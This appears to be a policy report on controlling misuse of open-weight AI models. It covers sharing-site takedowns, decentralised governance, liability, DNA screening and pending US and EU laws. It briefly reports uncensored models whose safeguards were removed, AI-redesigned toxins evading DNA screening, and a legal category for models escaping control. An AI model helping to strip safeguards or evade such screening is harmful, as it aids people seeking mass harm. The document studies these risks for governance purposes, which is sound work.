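A model-sharing site has more power than a licence because it can take a model down. Concordia AI and Z.AI consider these sites, along with the companies that deploy models, the main places where access can still be controlled after a release.

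So far, the sites have used this power sparingly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face that lacked the usual safeguards. The site had flagged 16.5% of them as violating its content policy, a label that marks their pages as not suitable for all audiences but doesn't stop anyone from downloading the models.

In September 2026, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 Hugging Face pages associated with removing safeguards. They included 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed versions, which need less memory to run. The two studies used different methods, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the number is growing. Hugging Face would have to do more than take down the originals, because there are more than twice as many compressed versions.

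A site shouldn't necessarily remove all of these models. A security team may need one that doesn't refuse to discuss attacks, and a novelist may want one that will write a violent scene. So unless a model's purpose is obvious, moderators have to guess from its files and description how people will use it.

A model's purpose is more obvious when it produces sexual images of a particular person. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, posted notices on some requests for images of real people. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), these notices prohibited sexual images and commercial use, and told the person depicted how to get the request removed. Civitai also banned all deepfakes of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites reports that people then moved about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face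 also prohibits sexual images made without consent.

Moving these models was easy because many are small. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 80% of Civitai's "Celebrity" models were tagged as LoRA adapters, which are small files that change what a larger model produces. Anyone who already has the larger model needs only the adapter.

Hugging Face eventually removed GPT-4Chan, but people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times by then, and Harris found it freely available elsewhere. Removal may stop a teenager who would have tried a deepfake model only because a popular site offered it, but it does little to stop someone willing to search.

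### Reporting accidents and attacks

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. Pilots have good reason to take part because they could die in a crash.

In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) suggest recording AI accidents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. This would make it difficult for a company to delete an embarrassing report, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone filed the report or that it was true.

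When a criminal runs his own copy of a model, no company has logs of its use to report. But if he attacks a hospital and the hospital reports what happened, other hospitals can fix the same weakness, even if nobody identifies the attacker or the model.

### Networks governed by votes and deposits

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees petitioned against the use of the company's technology in autonomous warfare, and managers gave up a military contract. Clifton and colleagues point out that the managers could reverse this decision because the employees had no binding vote. To govern AI projects, Clifton and colleagues propose decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on a blockchain about which projects to fund and who may use the results.

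One difficulty is deciding who gets a vote. If every account gets a vote, a single person can open a thousand accounts. If votes depend on how many tokens a member owns, the richest members can outvote the rest. The organisation could check that each account belongs to a different person, but a dissident may not want to prove her identity to strangers.

Voting can also spread dangerous knowledge. In an example from Clifton and colleagues, members must decide whether to continue research that could lead to a much more powerful system. They need to know what the research found, and any of them could leak it. The voters also may not represent the public. In an informal survey of 422 DAO participants, 79% were men aged 20 to 40.

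Long combines voting with a financial incentive. In Protocol Learning, people contribute computing power to train a model and receive ownership in proportion to their contribution. The network divides the model among their computers so that nobody can assemble a complete copy for less than the cost of training a new one. Customers pay to use the model, which gives the owners a return.

Contributors might try to collect their share without doing the work. One remedy is to require a deposit from each contributor, which the network destroys if it recalculates some of their work and finds it wrong. If cheating on one calculation saves £1 and the network checks one calculation in twenty, a deposit of more than £20 makes cheating unprofitable, because the expected loss is more than £1. This works even when contributors are anonymous, because the network already holds their deposits.

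But this check only shows whether someone did the arithmetic correctly, not what a customer did with the model's answers. Long's protection against misuse is that nobody has the full weights, so a criminal can't fine-tune away the model's refusals without the agreement of other members. The members therefore share a control point much like the one a company has over a hosted model.

They might also be unable to switch the model off. It keeps running as long as enough computers stay connected, and their owners lose income if they disconnect. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his proposal. In an emergency, outsiders could join a dangerous training run and ruin it with bad calculations, losing their deposits each time. But this would work less well as the network got better at detecting cheats, and the only option left might be to cut the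 physical connections between the computers.

When Long wrote in 2024, no system had all the features that Protocol Learning needs. One of the larger experiments he cites assumed that every participant was honest and trained a model with a billion weights, whereas Kimi K3 is 2,800 times larger.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes splitting up only the part of an AI system that chooses its next step of reasoning. Many computers would each hold a piece of that part and together work out the next step without revealing their pieces to one another. A harmless question might need no special approval, but one that drew on biology, chemistry and security might need trusted computers from each of those fields and a group responsible for governance.

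Goertzel acknowledges several ways this could fail. An approved group could still ask for something harmful, or someone could fill the group with fake members. Careless logging could expose the secret part of the system, and a patient observer could extract it from the system's answers. A new network would also have little protection until it had gained enough experience that a copied piece would be much weaker than the whole. The mathematics is at an early stage, so this research proposal is not yet evidence that such a network would be safe.

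### Who pays for the harm

The measures described so far mostly rely on people wanting to remain in a community. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes rules that developers and sharing sites can adopt themselves, but says these rules also need strong enforcement and suitable laws. Liability provides some of this enforcement by letting victims sue and prosecutors bring charges after harm occurs.

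Suppose a developer publishes a model, a stranger removes its refusals, someone else uploads a compressed version to a hosting site, and a criminal uses that version to attack a hospital. The hospital may be unable to find anyone except the developer and the hosting site. Casper and colleagues warn that long chains like this make it hard to decide who is accountable, and Concordia AI and Z.AI treat the question as unsettled.

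Harris, who used to work at Meta, would hold developers liable for negligence and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". He thinks liability alone isn't enough, and also wants licensing and a pause in releases. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes closing off access to open-weight models, but proposes that companies distributing them commercially pay for a proportionate share of foreseeable harm.

Liability can deter a person who weighs the consequences only if:

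*chance of being identified and punished × penalty > gain*

A criminal might expect to make £50,000 from an attack and regard the likely prison sentence as equivalent to losing £500,000. A 15% chance of punishment gives him an expected loss of £75,000, so he doesn't attack. If he can use a private model to cut that chance to 5%, the expected loss falls to £25,000 and the attack becomes worthwhile. The penalty would have to more than double, to over £1 million, to deter him again.

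No penalty deters someone who is sure he will stay anonymous, because he expects no punishment. Nor does it deter someone who plans to die in the attack, because he will not be alive to be punished. This weakness worries Bostrom, who expects a small number of people to want mass destruction whatever the punishment.

Developers are much easier to deter because they have offices and bank accounts. But a company worth £100 million can't lose more than that, so liability gives it little extra reason to avoid a pandemic that would cost trillions. A victim would also have to prove that the model made a difference. If courts made developers pay for every later misuse, careful ones might stop releasing models while developers beyond the courts' reach carried on. Holding developers liable only for negligence, such as skipping a test of how easily people can remove the safeguards, would reduce this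 problem.

A community that relies on liability still depends partly on central control, because courts are part of the state. The control now comes after someone suffers harm instead of before a person uses a model.

### Ostrom's pastures and downloaded models

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can sometimes protect a shared resource without a private owner or a central authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which their users had managed successfully for centuries. The ones that lasted had clear rules about who belonged, gave users a say in the rules, monitored reliably, and set penalties that started small and rose for serious or repeated offences.

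In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Cows are easy to count, and the official who caught a cheat kept half the fine.

People who download models meet few of these conditions. Nobody has a list of everyone with a copy of K3, and nobody can see what they do with it. A sharing site can impose graduated penalties, from a warning to a ban, but someone who already has the model doesn't need the site. Starting with small penalties also makes sense only if the community can survive a first offence.

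The conditions hold better for the companies that publish and host models. Frontier developers are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and their releases are public. Developers could plausibly agree on common tests and refuse to work with a company that skipped them. But American and Chinese developers answer to rival governments, and Ostrom found that communities do better when governments respect their right to make their own rules.

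A villager who puts too many cows on a shared pasture damages grass that his own cows need. A criminal who misuses K3 doesn't wear out the model, and most of the harm falls on strangers. Developers of open-weight models do all depend on the public's tolerance, because one disaster could lead governments to ban all their releases. They therefore have a selfish reason to police one another, but the risk of a ban doesn't give criminals a reason to avoid misuse.

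### Lessons from software flaws and dangerous biology

A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software usually reports it privately and publishes it only after the maker has had time to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. It reported in 2020 that makers fixed almost 98% of the flaws within the deadline. Security researchers developed this practice, known as coordinated disclosure, largely without being forced to. The researcher gets credit, the maker avoids public embarrassment, and its customers get safer software.

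Some people sell the flaws they find to spies or criminals instead of reporting them. Coordinated disclosure is still useful because each repair also protects customers against anyone who found the same flaw and kept it secret.

AI developers could use the same approach to reduce the risk of hacking. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could use the model to search widely used software for security flaws and report them to the software's makers. This would provide some of the benefit of a delay without keeping the model closed forever. But this works only for problems that someone can fix in time.

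In biology, the danger often lies in publication itself. By 2011, two research teams had made a deadly strain of bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked journals to leave out details that might help someone repeat the work, then supported publishing revised papers, which appeared in 2012. Researchers also voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year. In 2018, a Canadian team published how it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Other scientists objected that the paper would help people who wanted to recreate smallpox. A scientist needs only one willing journal, so the most permissive journal can undo the restraint of the rest, much as one AI developer can undo the restraint of nine others.

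Biologists can at least punish a colleague for breaking the rules. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies, researchers condemned him and his university dismissed him. In response, scientists also set up an international commission, which Clifton and colleagues cite as an example of a community developing its own ethical rules. But the existing norms hadn't stopped him, and it was a Chinese court that sent him to prison for three years.

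Both practices work mainly on people who want recognition from their profession. A biologist needs a laboratory and usually a grant, and a security researcher wants credit for the flaw she found. The practices are less likely to influence someone who downloads a model to write ransomware, because that person needs neither a grant nor credit.

### Most misuse is ordinary crime

Supporters of norms can reply that few criminals are skilled at staying anonymous, and fewer still are suicidal. A fraudster may run his model in private, but he still has to contact his victims and collect their money, and police can follow the payments. A schoolboy who makes sexual images of a classmate often shares them with people who know him. For crimes like these, the chance of punishment depends more on the police than on who controls the model.

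*Deepfakes on Demand* suggests that if regulators could act against people who make or use models of identifiable victims, fewer people would use such models on mainstream sites. This prediction is untested but plausible, because many of these users have jobs, families and reputations to lose. Harris also recommends acting at the points where harm reaches victims, such as social networks and suppliers of made-to-order DNA.

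Norms also don't need to prevent all misuse if society can cope with the rest. If sharing sites and prosecutors deter nine out of ten people who would have attacked hospitals, hospitals with good backups may be able to deal with the remaining attacks.

This reply is much weaker when a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose that 100 people are willing and able to attempt a biological attack, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. Deterring 90 of them lowers it to 40%, which is much better but still intolerable. The true figure may be higher, because the ten who remain would probably be the most determined. Goertzel compares a decentralised network to an immune system, with thousands of people looking for threats and repairing weaknesses, but he concedes that even the fastest response "cannot un-release a pathogen".

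Norms and liability may therefore be enough to prevent much fraud and harassment, provided that the police enforce the law. They can reduce hacking if software makers also use the time that AI developers give them to fix vulnerabilities. Preventing pandemics also requires measures that don't depend on the attacker's fear of punishment, such as checks on DNA orders.

### When a community becomes a censor

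A community that can exclude criminals can also exclude other people. Suppose the dissident who wants to check her phone for spyware uses a network like Goertzel's. Her question is about computer security, so several trusted members might have to approve it, and the network would keep a record of their decision. If most of them supported her government, they could refuse her or report her. She would have to persuade more people than if she used a company's service, and she might not know who they were.

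Banning someone from one site does little to prevent misuse or to censor, because people can use other sites. People could still find GPT-4Chan after Hugging Face removed it, and a dissident could find a banned political model in the same way. If every major site shared a list of banned users and files, they would stop more criminals, but anyone banned by mistake would have no major site left to use. The same is true if most people depend on a single site. Hugging Face already hosts a large share of the world's open models, and a ban there could ruin an honest developer while barely affecting a criminal who has his own copy.

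*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes safeguards against political abuse of controls built into AI chips. Several parties would have to agree before anyone could activate a restriction, a public log would record each decision, civil society groups would audit the system, and the powers would expire unless renewed. A sharing site could adopt similar rules, publishing the reason for each removal and letting uploaders appeal. Outsiders could then see whether the site was removing criticism of a government along with tools for fraud.

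Under such rules, people can download thousands of copies of a dangerous model while several parties discuss whether to remove it. A site could instead take the model down immediately and hear the appeal afterwards, but then one moderator could silence a critic until the appeal ended.

Sharing the decision among many people makes it harder for one of them to redirect the system in secret. That protection disappears if a few members own most of the voting tokens, and those members may be harder to remove than an elected government. Goertzel hopes reputation and constitutional limits will prevent this, but he lists the capture of a network's governance among the problems he and his colleagues haven't solved.

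## Which laws could limit misuse without creating unchecked power?

Norms and liability do little to stop someone who doesn't fear punishment, so several governments are considering laws that would apply before any misuse occurs. Such a law can block many harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and it can also give an official power that nobody can check.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) deals mainly with preventing misuse. Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages in which someone gets a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces a response, for example from the police. They argue that controls on capabilities are often blunt because they apply long before any harm occurs. The model's developer usually can't tell whether a question about the best way to break into a network comes from a thief or from the network's own security staff. That becomes clear at the response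 stage, when a detective finds the stolen files.

They call this the misuse-use trade-off and estimate it with two ratios:

*harm prevented ÷ legitimate value lost = value ratio × targetedness ratio*

The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of that harm that a control removes divided by the share of that value it removes.

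In an invented example, people misuse a service 10 times a year, doing £500,000 of damage each time, and use it legitimately 10,000 times, with each use worth £1,000. The harm is £5 million and the value £10 million, so the value ratio is 0.5. Closing the service would prevent all the harm but lose all the value, which is 50p of harm prevented for every pound of value lost. A filter that stops 80% of the misuses and 2% of the legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 40, and prevents £20 of harm for every pound of value lost. Real tools can be much less precise. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI program for detecting AI-written text that caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of other text, a targetedness ratio of less than 3.

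They still support early controls when later ones would be too weak, the possible harm is large, and a targeted control exists. A pandemic meets the first two conditions.

Their ratios don't measure how the holder of a control might use it. A filter that blocks 2% of requests scores well even if that 2% comes from the government's critics. A law must therefore also be judged by how much discretion it gives that holder to decide what is dangerous, whom to stop and for how long.

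The two tests can conflict. Anderljung and Hazell note that controls often work best when few people know the details, as speed cameras work best when drivers don't know where they are. They add that legal systems leave some rules vague on purpose, so that people can't stay just inside them. But vague rules with secret details are also the easiest to use against critics.

### Bans, tests and delays

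A ban on publishing model weights would target misuse poorly. Hospitals and dissidents would lose access to future models along with criminals, who could keep the copies they already have. A ban covering every model above a fixed size would leave officials little discretion, but it would give the developers of closed models, and any government able to pressure them, control over most access to the best AI.

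The broadest control before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would stop anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems built with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token of text. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold at:

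*10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens*

Moonshot used about that many for Kimi K2, an earlier and smaller model, so K3 probably exceeds the threshold. Unless the final law exempted existing copies, a hospital that fine-tuned K3 on its own records could be breaking it, and officials might have to inspect the hospital's computers to find out. A president could also prolong the pause by understaffing the department.

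Testing before release blocks less, because models that pass can be released. How much discretion it creates depends on what counts as passing and who decides. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, which would have the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic spying agency, test models. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to test the models. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may have reason to want early access to a model that is good at hacking.

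The bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway, so officials couldn't block it by delaying the review. This is a sensible rule for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw if a late test goes badly. But if the developer publishes the weights on day 61, it can't withdraw them when a test goes badly on day 70.

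For now, testing before release is voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before other trusted partners receive it. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), earlier drafts allowed 90 days, and the final order expressly rejects mandatory licensing.

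A law could also require staged access, in which vetted defenders get a model first and everyone else gets it on a fixed date. For most legitimate users, the only drawback is the wait. The model's holder still decides who counts as a defender, but an excluded hospital or newspaper gets the model on the fixed date. The benefit depends on which developers the law binds. If American developers wait 60 days and Chinese ones don't, American hospitals get no protected period before the next Chinese release. The hospitals do get some warning, because the best closed models usually reach the same ability several months earlier.

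Amodei's call for mandatory testing now includes giving government the power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he has also proposed, in an outline of 30 November, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This could slow a company that was using unreleased models to get far ahead of its rivals, a problem that public weights do little to prevent.

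### Chips, exports and hosting companies

Controls on chips act even earlier. They limit how many copies of K3 a government can run and what it can train next, but they can't remove copies people already have. They also restrict access to chips for hospitals and universities in the targeted countries.

Export controls give officials wide discretion, and the American experience suggests that officials can also misuse it by being too lenient. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Some of the approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms. Commerce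 agents also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, but outsiders can't easily check that because licensing decisions are mostly private.

Congress may soon take away some of this discretion. Lau and colleagues describe a proposal for the annual defence bill that would permanently bar Chinese buyers from the most advanced chips, even for remote use. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says action on chip exports is possible before the new Congress meets in January. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

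Export controls on weights work only before publication. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 therefore covered the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, but a year later it could still use its general export powers to shut foreigners out of Fable 5. China's draft controls of October 2026 include a similar exemption for published weights. The developer of a new model can tell from the draft's fixed thresholds whether it needs the state's permission to publish, but not whether it will get it.

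Laws could also place duties on hosting companies, since most people who want to run K3 rent the hardware and a host may notice an attack while it is happening. Cloud companies already check customers' identities to comply with American sanctions, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest extending those checks. Honest customers would lose little except some privacy, but the checks would create records of who rents computers, and the police could demand those records.

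A law could limit those records by covering only large customers. Running one copy of K3 takes ten or twelve accelerators, so a threshold of 100 accelerators would exempt both a newspaper running one copy and a gang that needed only one to attack a hospital. A threshold of ten would cover both, though the records would identify the gang only if it rented from a law-abiding host under its real name.

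### Checking orders for DNA and chemicals

Anderljung and Hazell describe a case in which controls on powerful AI models would have been useless. In 2021, two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-design program that normally avoids toxic molecules, and reversed the setting so that it looked for them. Within hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software.

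An attacker with a list of toxic molecules still has to get the ingredients and make the compound. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think checks on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more than restrictions on the software. The export controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention likewise focus on chemicals rather than information about them.

The same reasoning applies to a virus built from its genetic sequence. The attacker needs the DNA whether his instructions came from K3, a closed model he had tricked, a stolen model or a textbook. A supplier can compare his order with a list of dangerous sequences without knowing where he got the instructions, so the check works equally well for open and closed models and keeps working when somebody publishes a better model.

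Screening also does well on both tests. Few customers order listed sequences, and a vaccine laboratory can show why it needs them. The supplier has some power over biologists but none over what people may ask or read.

It has several leaks:

- Many suppliers have checked orders voluntarily since 2009, through an industry consortium, but an attacker needs only one that doesn't.
- Attackers can split or disguise an order. In 2023, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.
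- AI can redesign a toxin so that its DNA no longer resembles anything on the list. Microsoft scientists reported in 2025 that many such designs got past the screening software. After an update, it caught about 97% of those most likely to work.
- A laboratory with a desktop DNA printer doesn't need a supplier, unless the law makes the printer check each sequence itself.

Laws can close some of these gaps by requiring suppliers of made-to-order DNA to screen orders and undergo tests with disguised orders. Catching orders split among suppliers is harder, because the suppliers would have to share records of who buys what. Whoever ran that database would know a good deal about every biology laboratory in the country, so better screening would also give them more power. Some biological attacks don't need made-to-order DNA, so screening wouldn't prevent them.

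### The bills in Congress

The United States had no general federal law on frontier models in early December 2026. The table compares the main proposals that would let someone stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Main limits on that power | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | The Commerce Secretary | Written finding, expiry after 45 or 90 days, court review | In a House committee while a sponsor revises it |
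| SAFE AI Act | The federal government, in an emergency | Serious and immediate danger, due process | Outline published on 19 November |
| Senate draft | The federal government, to an extent still under discussion | Challenge in federal court | Talks stalled in late September |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Narrow list of harms, no other agency may act | Private draft shared with Congress |
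| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | Release allowed if the review is late | In two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Consultation with Commerce and intelligence officials | In a House committee |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed limits. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk would have to come from help with certain weapons, an attack or serious crime by the model itself, or a model escaping control. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order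 at a hearing, and the developer could then challenge it in court.

This precision limits the bill's control over open-weight models. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the estimate used above, K3 would reach that threshold only if it were trained on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. The official in charge of the rules could raise the threshold but not lower it. That stops a future government from extending its reach to small developers, but powerful models could fall below the threshold if training becomes more efficient. Only companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need continuous outside assessment, so a small company could publish a covered model without it.

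The weapons part of the definition covers only assistance that is "not otherwise publicly available". Once one open-weight model offers such assistance, a second model that offers the same may no longer qualify. This follows the logic of marginal risk, but it has the same problem of a rising baseline. The emergency orders also apply only to developers, so they would not affect copies that other people already had.

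Trahan has been rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the July version would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits or incident reports, but her 19 November outline would set a federal minimum and let states go further. She hadn't published the new text by 26 November. Lau and colleagues add that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing.

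The bipartisan SAFE AI Act would also set a minimum. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". How risky that authority is will depend on wording the sponsors are still drafting.

The Senate's draft is less settled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Senators disagreed about who should run the tests, and by 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). After the election, Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said he hoped the two parties could agree on catastrophic risk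 in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down the systems it covers. Nobody can do that after publishing a model's weights, so the Act would effectively ban open release of those systems. But it covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model that people download for free may never earn its developer that much.

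AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on 4 December about which ideas would become law or whether federal rules should override state ones. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto if every member votes, and Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back.

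Measures aimed at Chinese models are no further along. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Private users would keep their choice of model. The Trump administration has considered an even milder rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. It would block almost no legitimate use and give officials little discretion. Customers would learn about a risk, but the rule would not prevent it.

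Two House committees recommended public support for American open-weight models in November, but this remains a proposal. Dille (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union already has a law that treats open models more leniently until they become powerful. Since August 2025, developers who offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Those who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are excused from much of the documentation. K3 probably wouldn't qualify, because its licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate separate terms.

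The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers have to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, using criteria listed in the Act. This gives the Commission more discretion than a fixed threshold would, though developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

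The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall can't reach weights that people have already downloaded.

### What American courts require before the government stops a publication

An order not to publish a model's weights resembles an order not to print an article. American courts call this prior restraint and are very reluctant to allow it. In 1971, the Nixon administration sued to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The *Times* had to stop for about two weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the government hadn't justified the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't be sure publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

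In 1979, at the government's request, a federal judge blocked a magazine called *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The order had restrained only one publisher, so it became useless once another printed the information. An order against one AI developer has the same weakness if a rival publishes an equally capable model.

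In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set rules for systems that require permission before publication. The censor must go to court and prove its case. Any restraint before the court decides must be brief, and the decision must come quickly.

Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to limiting misuse without creating unchecked power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and that no other agency could suspend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would act first and the developer would have to ask for a hearing, though the Secretary would still have to justify the order. The difference matters most to small developers, which may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

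It is unclear whether court rulings that treat software as speech also protect model weights. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that export rules on encryption software were an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, so it isn't binding precedent. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in 2001, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because they are huge sets of numbers that people don't read for ideas.

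If a court did apply Stewart's standard, the government would rarely be able to block a release. Testers might estimate that a model raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 2% over ten years. That would be a terrible risk, but the damage would be neither certain nor immediate. A law that requires near-certainty can't prevent rare catastrophes, but if a small probability is enough, officials can stop a model based on an estimate that others can't easily refute. The FRONTIER Act's phrase, "foreseeable, material risk", leaves much of this problem to the Commerce Secretary and the courts.

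### If the government wants to keep itself in power

These limits work best against officials who are careless, overcautious or occasionally vindictive, and are less reliable against a president who is trying to make himself impossible to remove.

A judge can enforce a narrow definition, but a president could try to use a different law. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using that act. But it wouldn't clearly rule out an export-control order like June's, which cited national security. Anthropic's draft leaves less room for such an order because it would bar other agencies from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act also excludes "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would put few limits on an army that was replacing soldiers with AI, which Davidson and colleagues fear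 could make a coup possible.

If the criteria for an order are published, journalists and rival developers can notice when the order doesn't meet them. That helps as long as people can still publish the story and vote. Court review takes time. A judge set aside one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic nearly six months after Hegseth announced them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day order followed by a 90-day one could keep a model from an opposition party for 135 days, which is most of an election campaign. An expedited hearing could end the order sooner if the judges were independent and the government obeyed them.

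Dividing authority between two agencies achieves little if the president can dismiss the heads of both. The Kill Switch Act would make Homeland Security consult other officials, but they all serve the same president. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who writes the rules and licenses the auditors, and could also issue the emergency orders. A judge or a legislature led by another party is a more independent check.

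States can also act as an independent check. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in seek penalties against developers, so a company close to the president could still face penalties if the Justice Department ignored its violations. States would still have no power to stop the federal government from misusing a model. A federal minimum that lets states add stricter rules would preserve more state independence than the July text, but developers would have to follow several sets of rules.

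Outside auditors could expose a hidden loyalty or a secret deal between a developer and the government. But under the FRONTIER Act, they would need a government licence, which they could lose. Congress's own auditors would report each year on whether the outside auditors were independent of the AI industry, but not on whether they were independent of the president. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for dropping an earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Without them, an employee who reported a secret order could lose her job.

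An expiry date is the one limit that works when nobody acts, because the power lapses unless somebody renews it. It matters a great deal who can renew it. The Commerce Secretary could renew an emergency order himself by making a new finding. In the June House draft, the audit and transparency duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A president with an obedient majority could get either renewal, but in Congress he would have to win over more people, and do it in public.

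Governments can also pressure companies without using any of these powers. Lau and colleagues report that Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang as chief executive, and that the board did so. The June draft would have ordered a study of government pressure on AI companies (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). A study is a modest defence, but it could lead to a rule requiring officials to put such requests in writing.

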